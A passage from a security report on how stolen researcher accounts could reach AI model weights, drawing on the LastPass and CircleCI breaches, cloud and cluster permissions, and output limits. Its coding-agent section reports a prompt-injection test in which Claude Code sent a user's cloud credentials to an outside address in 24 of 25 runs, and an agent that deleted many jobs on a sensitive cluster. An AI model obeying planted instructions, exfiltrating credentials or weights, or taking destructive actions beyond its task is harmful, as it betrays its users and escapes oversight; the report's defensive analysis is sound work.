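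LastPass has since given all employees company laptops and phones, and forbidden them to work on personal devices without special approval. The last phones went out at the end of 2024, more than two years after the breach. The company banned linked vaults for its staff in May 2023, and issued hardware keys for logging in. It also bought a tool that scans code for embedded passwords and keys, which addresses the first step of the attack, and added its own security team to the mailing list.

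*LastPass Hack* (Comeau, 2023) lists changes to the cloud storage, which got less press attention but bear more directly on how far stolen credentials reach. LastPass deleted service accounts it no longer needed, reduced the permissions of the rest, and restricted the network addresses they could connect from. It also stopped its developers from creating long-lived accounts in the new development environment. The address restrictions may make a copied access key useless on an outsider's computer.

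### CircleCI: an engineer who could make production tokens

CircleCI automatically builds and tests its customers' software. It needs access to their code repositories and often their cloud accounts, so customers give it keys and tokens. An intruder who reads CircleCI's databases may therefore be able to get into many other companies' systems. The account below comes from the company's own incident report (CircleCI, 2023), which outside specialists helped prepare by checking its findings.

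On 16 December 2022, malware infected an engineer's laptop, and the antivirus software didn't detect it. The malware copied a single sign-on session cookie that worked on any machine, so the intruder could impersonate the engineer from a remote computer.

By 19 December the intruder was exploring. The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production, the live systems that serve customers, so anyone with the engineer's session could generate them too. The intruder was no longer limited to what the engineer's account could open directly, and could use it to issue credentials for systems that held customers' secrets.

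On 22 December the intruder copied data from several databases and other stores. The data included customers' tokens, keys and environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and often contain passwords. CircleCI had encrypted all of this on disk, but the intruder also extracted encryption keys from a program running on one of the production machines. CircleCI says only that this may have let the intruder decrypt the data, and it advised customers to assume that the intruder had done so.

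The theft ended six days after the infection. CircleCI learned of a problem on 29 December, when a customer reported suspicious activity involving a token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. It shut off the engineer's access at 16:35 UTC on 4 January 2023, 19 days after the infection and 13 days after the last unauthorised activity in its production systems.

Closing the account did not protect the data the intruder had already copied. Two hours later, CircleCI removed production access from nearly all its employees, although it had no sign that anyone else's account was affected. It replaced every production machine that might have been exposed and spent the following days revoking customers' tokens. Revoking the GitHub tokens alone took from 31 December to 7 January, partly because GitHub limits how fast a company can make such requests. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five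 customers had told it about break-ins, but it could not check the other customers' systems.

CircleCI limited production access to a small number of employees and made them authenticate again before using it. It also planned to replace lasting permissions with temporary ones, which would make any token stolen in future less useful.

CircleCI writes in its report that the attacker got in through one employee's laptop, but that "a security incident is a systems failure" and the company is responsible for building layers of safeguards. This is partly courtesy to a colleague, but it is also the more useful view, because some laptop at a large company will eventually pick up malware that the antivirus software misses. The company has more control over what the account on that laptop can do.

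### What carries over to model weights

An audit of who can reach an AI company's weights has to cover the credentials each account can produce as well as the files it can open. A researcher in the position of CircleCI's engineer wouldn't be on the list of people with permission to read the checkpoint store, but could create a token for a service account and read whatever that account can read. The right to issue tokens therefore counts as access, as does the ability to add names to the list or reset another person's login.

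The LastPass developer's access was even less direct. By reading code, the intruder got one of the three necessary keys, and that key was encrypted. No sensible list of "people with access to backups" would have included the developer. But when LastPass decided which keys to replace after the first intrusion, it would have done better to ask what the intruder still needed and how many people could supply it.

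Encryption at rest makes files on a disk unreadable to anyone without the key. This protects well against a stolen disk or a thief who can only copy files. But a program has to decrypt the data to work with it, so either the key or the decrypted data is in the machine's memory while it does so. An intruder who can read that memory can take whichever is there, as the intruder at CircleCI did.

Model weights are similarly exposed whenever a job is using them. An account that can read the job's memory or run code inside it can get the weights, however well the company has encrypted the files.

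The customer vaults stolen from LastPass were still encrypted, because the company never held the keys to them. An AI company can't do the same for a model it runs itself, since its own machines have to decrypt the weights. It could come closer with unused old checkpoints by keeping their keys off the cluster until someone needs the checkpoints, but the keys would have to be stored somewhere properly separate. LastPass had also encrypted a database containing the secrets behind its customers' one-time codes and stored the database's key separately, but Toubba lists that key among what the intruder stole.

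Having few people with access is usually good, for reasons discussed later under limiting access, but it also gives an attacker a short list of targets. LastPass had four key holders, and compromising any one of them was enough. The company kept the storage key separate from the other two keys, apparently to avoid losing everything at once. But an engineer's vault held both the access key and the decryption key, so an intruder who already had the code needed only that one vault. If different people had held those two keys, the intruder would have had to break into a second person's vault as well.

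Hiding the names of the key holders probably won't work for long. Colleagues need to know whom to ask for access, so the names tend to end up in the wiki. A company is safer assuming that a thief will find them and giving the key holders the best protection first. The LastPass case suggests that this protection should extend to their home computers, or at least that nothing on those computers should give access to the company's keys.

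### Where the comparison is weaker

The most obvious difference from model weights is size. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, and a customer's token is usually a short piece of text. LastPass's backups were larger, but they were mainly text records such as names, web addresses and encrypted passwords. The ICO doesn't give their size, though they were probably much smaller than the 2.1 terabytes of weights in a model with 1.05 trillion parameters.

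Still, size alone wouldn't have stopped the LastPass intruder. By LastPass's dates, the intruder copied the database over 14 days. Moving 2.1 terabytes in that time takes an average of about 1.7 megabytes (14 megabits) per second, which many home internet connections can manage. CircleCI's intruder, who copied everything on one day, would have needed about 24 megabytes per second. Defenders are more likely to notice a large transfer, but only if they measure or limit how much data leaves the network. At LastPass, the intruder downloaded backups for weeks, and the eventual alerts were about something else.

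Neither company was an AI laboratory, and none of the three employees was a researcher. The developer wrote product code, and the other two helped run their companies' infrastructure. Their closest counterparts at an AI company are the engineers who maintain the training cluster and its storage. Many researchers can't issue production tokens, and few are likely to keep the decryption key for the company's backups in their password vaults, so the same attack might fail early if it started from a researcher's account.

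Two breaches also can't show how often such a chain succeeds, because companies rarely publish detailed reports about intruders who stole a laptop session but got no further.

In one respect, though, a researcher may start closer to the model weights than either company's engineer was to the production secrets. CircleCI's intruder had to use the engineer's right to generate access tokens to reach a machine where the decrypted secrets were in use. A researcher who evaluates models can often run her own code on a machine where the decrypted weights are in use, as part of her daily work.

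## Listing the checkpoints an account can read directly

To find out which checkpoints a researcher's stolen account could open, a company needs an access inventory, which lists every copy of the weights and who can read each one. RAND's SL2 requires something close to this. The security team must track which people, devices, services and roles can reach which resources, and frequently remove permissions nobody needs any more.

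The work is easiest in this order:

1. Find every copy of the weights.
2. List the identities that can read each copy, wherever their permission comes from.
3. Replace every group and inherited role with the names of the people who hold it.
4. Compare the people who can read each copy with the people who did so in the last 90 days.

Sorting the finished list by person shows which checkpoints each account can read directly. A thief could use the list to choose which account to steal, so it shouldn't go in the wiki.

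### Finding every copy

The training system's records are a good start because they usually list what each job saved and where. They won't list copies that researchers made by hand, and they may leave out backups and the copies that servers keep on their own disks to run the model. Someone has to search the storage for those.

Weights are easy to search for because they are so large, but a search for files of the expected size will miss some copies. A checkpoint is split across many files, so measuring whole folders works better. Researchers also make smaller versions. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each parameter takes only 4 bits, which would shrink the 1.05-trillion-parameter model from 2.1 terabytes to about 525 gigabytes. Even part of a model, perhaps 25% of the weights, might provide dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts (a design that uses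 only some of its parts for each piece of text). A quarter of the 4-bit version is about 131 gigabytes, so a search for copies of this model should cover every folder above roughly 100 gigabytes. This search will also find a lot of training data, which people can usually rule out by file format.

The inventory doesn't need to include every model. Researchers train many small ones for experiments, and RAND excludes models whose weights aren't critical to secure. But someone should decide explicitly which models to leave out, or people will tend to leave out whatever is tedious to list.

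At SL2, RAND allows untracked copies of the weights on other servers as long as they are subject to the same rules as the original, including encryption, access control and logging. The company must either block copies that would break the rules or search for them regularly. SL2 also bans copies on laptops and prohibits storing weights as "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system." A researcher who copies a checkpoint into her own folder on the cluster has probably broken that last rule.

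SL3 forbids researchers from making any copies of the weights. The weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, which may include separate copies for training, research and production. A regular search for unauthorized copies is still worthwhile at SL3 because it is the simplest way to check whether the ban is working.

### Who can open a bucket or a cluster folder

Most checkpoints are stored in cloud buckets or on a file system that all the machines in a cluster share. A bucket is a named container for files, which the company rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google.

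Each request to a private bucket includes proof of identity, and the provider checks whether any rule allows that identity to read the file. The rule may be in the bucket's own policy, in a role the person holds, or at a higher level. Google Cloud, for example, groups buckets into projects, and permission to read files, when granted for a project, applies to every bucket in it.

A shared file system usually works like the disk of an ordinary Linux computer. Each file has separate permissions for its owner, its group and everyone else. The cluster's machines attach the file system as if it were a local folder, and in many set-ups the file server accepts whatever user number a machine sends with a request. Someone with administrator rights on one of those machines may therefore be able to read anyone's files. Companies can prevent this by requiring users to prove their identity cryptographically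 to the file server, but that is harder to run, especially for jobs that last for weeks.

| | Cloud bucket | Shared cluster file system |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | The provider verifies it for each request | The file server often relies on the machine that sends the request |
| Sources of read permission | The bucket's policy, the person's roles, and roles on the whole project or company | The file's owner, its group, the setting for everyone else, and sometimes an extra list of names |
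| Permissions on a new copy | Mostly those of the bucket that receives it | Those of the new file, which a group or every user can often read |
| Record of who read a file | Available, but often off until the company turns it on | Often none |

Both kinds of storage tend to let in more people than an auditor would expect from reading the policy. Suppose a bucket's own policy names only the 25 people training a model. Someone once gave the whole research department, 300 people including those 25, permission to read everything in the project. Another 40 people, the company's infrastructure engineers, can read every bucket the company has. An auditor who reads only the bucket's policy counts 25 readers, but 340 people can open the checkpoint. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights.

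Groups can also contain other groups, so one line in a policy may cover several teams that nobody had in mind when writing it. The inventory has to list the individual members of every group, including nested ones. It should also include anyone who can change the policy or add members to a group.

Some of those names will belong to people outside the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have received laptops from the AI developer Anthropic. They also have access to internal tools, roughly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. Neither article mentions access to model weights, and the evaluators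 may not have any. But their accounts belong in the inventory, because a thief can steal an evaluator's session as easily as an employee's.

The count can also be too high. A rule elsewhere may block some of the 340 people, and others may lack permission to use the decryption key. Until someone has tested those restrictions, it is safer to leave their names on the list.

Few companies seem ready to produce such a list quickly. Permiso, a security company, surveyed 512 organisations for a 2026 report and found that only 46% had a comprehensive view of all the identities in their systems. Only 29% could work out within minutes how far a compromised identity reached. The others took hours or days, by which time the thefts described earlier could be well under way.

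### Comparing permission with use

The last step requires a record of who read each copy. Even at SL1, RAND includes logging which account accessed the weights and when. A company that has never logged reads of its buckets will have to turn logging on and wait 90 days. For a shared file system, it may need to add monitoring software or make people open checkpoints through a service that keeps its own log.

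At companies in general, people and programs use very little of the access they have. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports on a 2026 analysis by the security companies Oso and Cyera of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, 96% of which went unused over 90 days. Microsoft's older *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they had in the cloud.

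Those percentages sound worse than they are because a single role can include hundreds of permissions, such as permission to list files or delete a bucket, and someone who uses the role every day can still leave most of them unused. A count of identities is more useful. NHIMG's *Unused cloud permissions are widening enterprise blast radius* cites Sonrai Security's finding that 92% of identities with access to sensitive permissions didn't use them in 90 days. Of those idle identities, 87% belonged to machines, so even this figure is weak evidence about people. Oso and Sonrai sell products for managing permissions, so they benefit from large numbers.

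No AI laboratory seems to have published comparable figures for its checkpoints, so outsiders don't know how many people can read them or how many do. Researchers might use more of their access than office staff do, since working with checkpoints is part of their job.

A researcher who works with checkpoints every day may never open the files herself. If her jobs read them through a service account, the logs will show those reads under the service account's name and none under hers. The company can then remove her own read permission without interrupting her work. This may be the easiest permission to remove in the whole inventory, but removing it closes only the direct route to the checkpoints.

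A permission that nobody has used for 90 days may still be needed, for example by someone who opens a two-year-old checkpoint twice a year to reproduce a result. That person can request access each time, so the company doesn't have to leave the permission in place between uses. Recent use doesn't prove that a permission is legitimate. If an account has read 40 checkpoints unrelated to its owner's project, someone should ask the owner about it before marking the permission as needed.

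### Research habits that widen access

Much of the unnecessary access comes from habits that save researchers time. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* explains that people grant broad permissions when they set up a system, because they don't yet know exactly what it will need, and rarely cut them back. They also copy existing roles because that is faster than writing new ones. If a company simply removes the access, researchers will complain and probably find workarounds, so it helps to offer something almost as convenient.

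Keeping every training run in one bucket is convenient because scripts need only one location and anyone can compare last night's run with last year's. But an account that can read one run can often read all of them. Administrators can write separate rules for folders inside a bucket, but these rules are easy to get wrong. It is easier to give each new large run its own bucket, in a project where few people have inherited roles, and to move the most sensitive old runs when there is time. The test scores and training curves that most people want to compare can stay in a shared bucket that contains no weights.

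Team-wide read groups let new researchers start work on their first day. SL2 permits them, since RAND's list of relevant employees at that level "includes the full relevant development team." That may be reasonable for a team of 15, but it is harder to justify for a department of 300. The company can keep the large group for code and results and create a small one for each important model. Each small group needs an owner who approves new members, and each membership needs an end date. The end date matters most, because access then expires without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

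Scratch space is fast temporary storage on the cluster. Researchers copy checkpoints there because loading terabytes from a distant bucket is slow, and someone debugging may load the same model ten times in a day. The copies don't inherit the bucket's access restrictions, and on many clusters anyone with an account can read them by default. A shared cache gives researchers the same speed. It keeps one copy on fast storage, applies the original's access list, and deletes the copy after about a week without use. Until the company builds one, it can make new files in scratch space private by default and delete old ones automatically.

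Researchers keep old checkpoints because they can't recreate them without repeating the training, and because nobody knows which one a future experiment will need. A team that saves the weights of a 2.1-terabyte model once a day during a 90-day run ends up with 90 copies, or 189 terabytes. An early copy may be of little use to a thief, but the last few are probably almost as capable as the finished model. Deleting the optimizer's data saves a lot of disk space but doesn't protect the weights. A better policy is to keep a few checkpoints from each stage of training where researchers can use them, move the others to an archive that only two or three people can open, and set a date for deleting the archived copies. Researchers will object less to archiving than to deletion, and archiving limits what their accounts can reach almost as much.

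When a researcher changes projects, she usually asks for access to the new one on the same day. She has no reason to ask anyone to remove her old access, and former colleagues may still want her help. After several moves, she may be able to read more checkpoints than the head of any one project, which makes her account especially valuable to a thief. Many companies already record who works on what, and if they link group membership to that record, old access can end automatically after a handover period of, say, two weeks. A company without such a record can ask project leads to confirm their member lists every quarter, but busy people tend to approve such lists without reading them.

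Shared notebooks often come with storage already attached, so that people can open data without setting up credentials. The notebook server may read that storage under a single identity. In that case, anyone who can open the notebook can read whatever the server can, including checkpoints whose access lists don't include them. The storage log shows only the server's identity, which makes it hard to tell who read what. For the inventory, everyone who can open the notebook counts as a reader of every checkpoint attached to it.

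Some administrators attach the storage as read-only, which protects the checkpoints from damage but still lets a thief copy them. The simplest fix is to attach datasets and results to shared notebooks, but not checkpoints. Researchers who need weights in a notebook can start a private one under their own identity, so the storage system checks their permission and records their name.

### Coding agents that use a researcher's account

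A coding agent is an AI system that completes tasks by reading files and writing and running programs. Researchers often start one from their own command line, where it can use their files and credentials without further setup. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's machine with access to the user's files, command line and network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that such agents would be of limited use without that access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give its AI enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine.

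METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic has published the clearest figure for how many agents it uses. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the four companies seems to have published how many of its agents run under an employee's own account, or how many can read checkpoints.

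An agent with a researcher's permissions gives an attacker another way to use her account, though it doesn't by itself let the account reach more checkpoints. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by emailing a colleague a prompt and asking them to run it. The prompt looked like ordinary setup steps but included instructions for Claude Code to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. In 25 repeated attempts, Claude Code sent the credentials 24 times, and the attacker never needed the colleague's password or session.

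Anthropic concluded that training the model to refuse couldn't solve this problem, because the instructions came from the user and looked legitimate. Asking users to approve each action doesn't help much either, since they approved about 93% of requests. The company recommends keeping credentials where the agent can't read them and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts what the agent can do on the computer, blocks network connections by default but lets the agent read files. The agent could therefore still read a checkpoint folder attached to the same machine.

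Agents may also let a thief use the permissions of people whose accounts are still secure. When Anthropic's staff discussed the working prompt in their internal chat, someone noted that some of the company's agents read it. The staff added a marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. Anthropic doesn't report that any did. But a thief with one researcher's chat account could post similar instructions in a busy channel and wait for a colleague's agent to follow them.

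Monitoring catches some of this. Mint reports that every action on Anthropic's main platform passes through an automatic check before it happens, and that in August the check blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions. Other agents have run unmonitored. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how one employee's agent led to the deletion of many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, which Anthropic discovered only because of the deletion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

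Agents also make the 90-day comparison less reliable. If an agent searches every folder it can open to find one configuration file, the logs may record the researcher as using permissions she has never needed. A thief is also harder to notice in such an account, because opening hundreds of files in an hour has become normal.

Giving the agent its own account solves several of these problems. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. For each session, that machine receives a token with reduced permissions, which the company can revoke without affecting the user's access. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes a different arrangement for an agent that works with a team in a chat channel. An administrator creates the agent's accounts, and its permissions depend on the channel instead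 of the person asking.

That second arrangement can recreate the team-wide read group. If the agent in a channel can read a checkpoint, everyone in the channel may be able to make it do so, and the inventory should list them all as readers. Separate accounts also need narrow permissions, which they often lack. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* reports that 52% of non-human identities hold critical excessive permissions.

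Agents with their own accounts can do a large share of ordinary software work. ZenML's *Building and Operating Claude Code with AI Agents at Scale* (2026) credits Claude Tag with 65% of the code changes to Anthropic's products. Research may be harder to separate this way, because an agent debugging a training run might need the checkpoint itself. Anthropic has not yet settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

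Researchers can run their agents on machines that have the code and test results but no attached checkpoint storage or personal cloud credentials. Most coding tasks don't require the weights, and for the few that do, the researcher can open the checkpoint herself.

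## Reading weights by submitting a training job

A researcher's jobs can still read checkpoints under a service account after her name is taken off every access list. A thief with her login can also submit jobs and choose the code they run.

### From the queue to the results

A job consists of some code and a request for machines to run it on. On most clusters it goes through these steps:

1. The scheduler checks that the researcher may use the queue and that her team has enough quota, which is its share of the processors. These checks exist to share out expensive hardware. A job that only copies files needs very little of it, so it passes easily.
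2. When machines are free, the scheduler starts her code on them under some identity, which may be her own or a service account.
3. The code requests the checkpoint. The machine usually supplies the identity's credentials automatically, so that researchers don't have to put passwords in their code.
4. The checkpoint store checks that identity, which may not be the researcher's, and sends the files. The code now has the decrypted weights in memory and can do anything with them that it could do with other numbers.
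5. The job writes text to its logs as it runs. It also saves artifacts, which are files such as charts, test scores and new checkpoints, to storage that the researcher can usually read.

Google's managed training service, long known as Vertex AI and now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, makes the later steps very convenient. Google Cloud presents the buckets a job may open as a folder on each machine, so the code can read a checkpoint like any other file. The service also collects whatever the program prints. Customers can't get into the machines after a job ends, so the code has to save its model elsewhere first, and Google recommends that long jobs save their progress at least every four hours. A company therefore can't simply forbid jobs to write large files, since training jobs do so routinely.

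### Whose permissions the job uses

Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, typically runs each job as the person who submitted it. On a shared file system, a researcher's job can therefore open only the files she can. Submitting a job doesn't let a thief read anything her account couldn't already read, so the access inventory covers both direct reads and reads through a job.

Clusters of rented cloud machines are an exception. Each machine may have its own cloud identity, which any program running on it can often use. A Slurm job might then use the researcher's permissions to open the shared file system but the machine's permissions to open a storage bucket.

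Kubernetes, by contrast, divides a cluster into namespaces and runs the jobs in each namespace under service accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who can create jobs in a namespace can run them as any service account there, and so gets the access of all of them. The jobs can also attach the namespace's storage volumes and read its stored passwords and keys. The guide advises administrators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak and to put resources that need different levels of trust in different namespaces. If a whole research department shares one namespace and a single service account there can read an important checkpoint, anyone in the department who can create jobs can read it too.

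A thief might not need to submit a job. One Kubernetes permission looks read-only but lets its holder run commands inside every job on a machine, and those commands bypass the audit log and the admission policies. Someone else's job may already have the weights in memory, so anyone with this permission should be counted among the people who can reach the weights.

Unless the customer chooses another account, jobs on Google's service run under a service agent, an account that Google creates for the customer's project. A job running under the service agent can open every bucket in the project.

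### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a computing company. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same folder.

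Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. That user wasn't allowed to write to the file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without access to the billing file could not name it as the output.

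An AI company could make the same mistake with a fine-tuning service. A researcher names a checkpoint to start from and a folder for the result. The service reads the checkpoint under its own account, trains it a little further and saves the new weights in her folder. If the service never checks whether she is allowed to read the original, she can get a nearly identical model without breaking into anything.

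A job that runs the researcher's own code is even more dangerous. Tymshare's user could only pass a file name to a program that someone else had written. The researcher, or a thief using her account, chooses the files and also writes the program, which runs with the service account's permissions.

### Google's shared accounts, 2024 to 2026

Security companies have demonstrated this problem on Vertex AI several times. In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two weaknesses in the service in *ModeLeak*. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined the service for another security company, XM Cyber, in *Double Agent*. Two months later, Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined the accounts behind AI agents that customers run on Vertex AI.

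| Finding | What someone needed | What it opened | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2024 | Permission to create a training job | Every bucket in the project, including permission to change or delete it | Fixes to the service |
| Unit 42, 2024 | A model with malicious code in it, which a customer then deployed | The other models deployed in the project | Fixes to the service |
| Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026 | A read-only "viewer" role in a project with a Ray cluster | Administrator rights on the cluster's main machine, and through its service agent the project's buckets | "Working as intended", though Google passed the report to its product team |
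| Unit 42, March 2026 | Control of a deployed AI agent | Read access to every bucket in the project | Clearer documentation, and advice to use a custom service account |

The second finding included fine-tuned language models, for which Google had disabled the export button. Unit 42 found their adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves, in storage that the deployed model's service account could read. Unit 42 writes that it could export every model deployed in the project, including language models, but the only language-model files it shows are adapters. Disabling the button gave little protection because the service account could still read the files.

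The viewer role matters when counting who can run jobs. An administrator might reasonably give it to a whole department so that people can check on their colleagues' jobs. Shparaga and Hasson found that the role also let people open a command line on the machine that coordinates the cluster. Google's limits on the stolen credentials prevented them from creating further credentials, but they could still read and write storage.

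Unit 42 doesn't explain what Google changed in its 2024 fixes. According to Google Cloud's current documentation, training jobs can still access every bucket in the project by default, so the fixes may not have narrowed that access. A company that keeps its checkpoints in the same project as its training jobs has to narrow the access itself.

Companies that sell cloud security ran these demonstrations, and none of them reports a real theft of weights by this route. The largest AI developers may also run their own clusters instead of using Google's managed service. But the attacks worked because less powerful users could control code that ran under a powerful default account, and the Kubernetes guidance warns of much the same problem.

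### Ray's optional login

Ray is a framework for running a program across many machines. People submit jobs to it through an interface that for years required no authentication, so anyone who could connect to the interface could run code on the cluster.

According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, the security company Bishop Fox discovered the flaw in August 2023, and the first attacks came the following month. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes that it is a flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records Anyscale's position that Ray is meant to run only inside a strictly controlled network.

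Since version 2.52.0, customers have been able to require a token from anyone who submits a job, but they have to turn this on themselves. The security company VulnCheck reported the default setting as a separate vulnerability, according to *CVE-2025-34351* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The report was rejected from the CVE catalogue, partly because the setting was consistent with Anyscale's security model.

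Anyscale is right that outsiders shouldn't be able to connect to a training cluster, but a thief with a researcher's session and laptop is already inside the controlled network. If the company hasn't turned on token authentication, the thief can run code with the Ray cluster's permissions even if the researcher has never used Ray, and the cluster may have no record of whose account sent the job. Turning on tokens fixes the missing record only if each person has a separate token. Scripts that now connect without logging in would also need some changes.

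### A job identity no wider than its submitter's

The safest rule is that a job can read a checkpoint only if the person who submitted the job can. Running every job under its submitter's account enforces this rule, but it is awkward for long runs. The submitter's login may expire within hours, and a six-week run shouldn't stop because the researcher who started it has left the company.

Companies can keep service accounts and still follow the rule if they check that anyone submitting a job is allowed to use the account it will run under. Google calls this permission "act as", and Amazon has a similar one called PassRole. The check has to cover the default account too. Google Cloud has a setting that makes jobs on a given resource run under an account the customer chose instead of the default service agent.

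This check is easy to apply to the wrong identity because many researchers submit jobs through another program, which passes them to the cloud. For example, Prefect, which makes software for running automated workflows, requires its submitting agent to have permission to act as the job's account, but that doesn't establish whether the researcher behind the request has that permission. In the job queues of Weights & Biases, whose software tracks machine-learning experiments, the queue's settings can name the account that jobs will use. Anyone who can add a job to such a queue can use that account, so only people who may read the checkpoints should be able to add jobs.

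Giving each research project its own service account is easier than checking each person's access to every file. If a cluster holds checkpoints from 30 projects and a researcher works on two of those projects, a thief who submits jobs as her can read only those two projects' checkpoints. With one shared account, the thief could read all 30 projects' checkpoints. Separate accounts limit the thief only if the cluster checks, when a job is submitted, that the user is allowed to run it under the chosen account.

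Limiting each account to one project's weights adds administrative work and some friction when research crosses project boundaries. A researcher who wants to compare models from two projects needs an account that can read both, and after a few such requests someone will propose an account that can read everything. It is better to create a temporary account that can read only those two projects and delete it after the comparison.

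Google Cloud also limits customers to 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service. Batch inference, which runs a model on a large set of inputs, uses Google's service agent to read storage even if the customer has chosen another account. A separate cloud project is therefore safer than a separate account for the most sensitive checkpoints, because the default agent has automatic access only to buckets in its own project.

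### Approved images

An image is a package containing a program and the software it needs to run. Companies can set a cluster to run only images that their security team has built or checked. This helps against malicious code that arrives with somebody else's software, such as the poisoned model in Unit 42's test, which a researcher might download from a public site in good faith.

Requiring an approved image does much less against a thief with a researcher's account. Google's service, for instance, lets users submit a short script to run inside one of Google's images. The script can copy the weights even if the image is trustworthy. An approved image prevents this only if it also fixes which program runs and which settings the user can change.

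Requiring approved images means researchers have to wait for new software. New machine-learning libraries appear constantly, and a team that waits two weeks for one will look for a way round the rule. The security team also has to rebuild the images whenever someone finds a flaw in their software. As a related measure at SL3, RAND recommends frequently comparing all software that protects the weights with a read-only reference copy. This can reveal that somebody has altered an approved program, but only if the company has such a copy and keeps it current.

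### Reviewing code when the research is new code

Under RAND's SL2, any code that can access the weights counts as sensitive, so only relevant employees should work on it. At SL3, at least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they happen. RAND accepts that this review may cause a significant delay. A thief with one researcher's account would therefore need a second person to approve the code that steals the weights.

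One objection to requiring review before code runs is that it would slow research. A researcher may change her program 20 times in a day, and most of the changes will turn out to be useless. If each change has to wait for a reviewer, she will test fewer ideas, and the company will fall behind competitors that don't require review. AI coding agents make this worse because they can write programs much faster than anyone can review them.

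The objection holds if every job has to be reviewed. Suppose 300 researchers each submit ten jobs a day and each review takes ten minutes. Reviewing would then take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. But many experiments use small models that nobody needs to protect. If only one job in 20 loads a sensitive checkpoint, reviewing those jobs takes 25 hours a day, or about three people's work. A large company can afford that, though the delay would still annoy the researchers affected.

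Reviewers also miss things, especially when they're in a hurry. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position, which looks harmless but can extract the entire model if someone runs it often enough. Reviewing only the code that loads the checkpoint doesn't help much either, because the rest of the program can then read the weights from memory.

For flexible research, RAND proposes letting approved people run any code on the weights in an environment that limits how much data can leave. This suggests a workable rule for sensitive checkpoints: a job may run unreviewed code or write large outputs, but not both. The code for a six-week training run rarely changes, so the company can review it and let the job save full checkpoints. A researcher trying out an idea can run unreviewed code immediately if she only needs a table of scores back.

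This still leaves some research out. RAND points out that popular tools for debugging and interpretability give users full access to the weights. Interpretability work may also need far more output than a table of scores. Some of this work can go through interfaces that keep the weights out of the researcher's code. The rest needs either a code review or an environment where researchers can analyse large results without exporting them.

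### Limiting where a job can write

A training job's checkpoints need terabytes of storage, while its scores, charts and error messages have to reach the researcher. The company can send the checkpoints to a protected store that the submitter can't read directly, and limit the size of all other output, including logs.

New checkpoints should have the same access list as the checkpoint they came from. Otherwise, the fine-tuning service described above will put a readable copy of a restricted model in the folder of anyone who submits a job. A stricter list is sometimes appropriate, if fine-tuning has given the model a dangerous ability that the original lacked.

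RAND suggests an output quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher who runs their own code on the weights. At that rate, a thief with one account would need almost 11 years to copy a quarter of the 4-bit version of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model, about 131 gigabytes. RAND also suggests a hard limit on how many accounts get a quota, such as 50. But 50 accounts could together take out 600 gigabytes in a year, more than the whole 4-bit version, so the total needs a limit too. RAND's example is 1% of the size of the weights a year. RAND advises using the size of the 4-bit version when setting limits, which makes the total about 5 gigabytes a year. A single researcher using her full quota would reach that in just over five months.

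A monthly quota of one gigabyte is plenty for scores and charts, but very little for saving a model's internal activity on thousands of texts. A researcher might also use it up by accident with a badly written debugging log. The company needs a quick way to grant more, with a second person's approval, or researchers will look for ways around the limit.

The company also has to control which storage a job can write to, even if it limits traffic leaving its network. An approved list of network addresses may not be precise enough, because a cloud provider's customers often share the same storage service. Unit 42 found a weakness of this kind in Google's software in 2026. If a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, the software made a bucket name from the project's identifier and region but didn't check who owned the bucket. An outsider who had already created a bucket with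 that name would receive the model.

A rule that allows any connection to Google's storage would probably have let that upload through. The rule should name the company's own buckets, and the job's identity should have permission to write only to the ones it needs. This is less convenient for researchers, who can no longer send results straight to a university colleague's bucket, for example. They can save the results inside the company first and ask someone to approve the transfer.

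## Collecting further credentials from chat, wikis and shared drives

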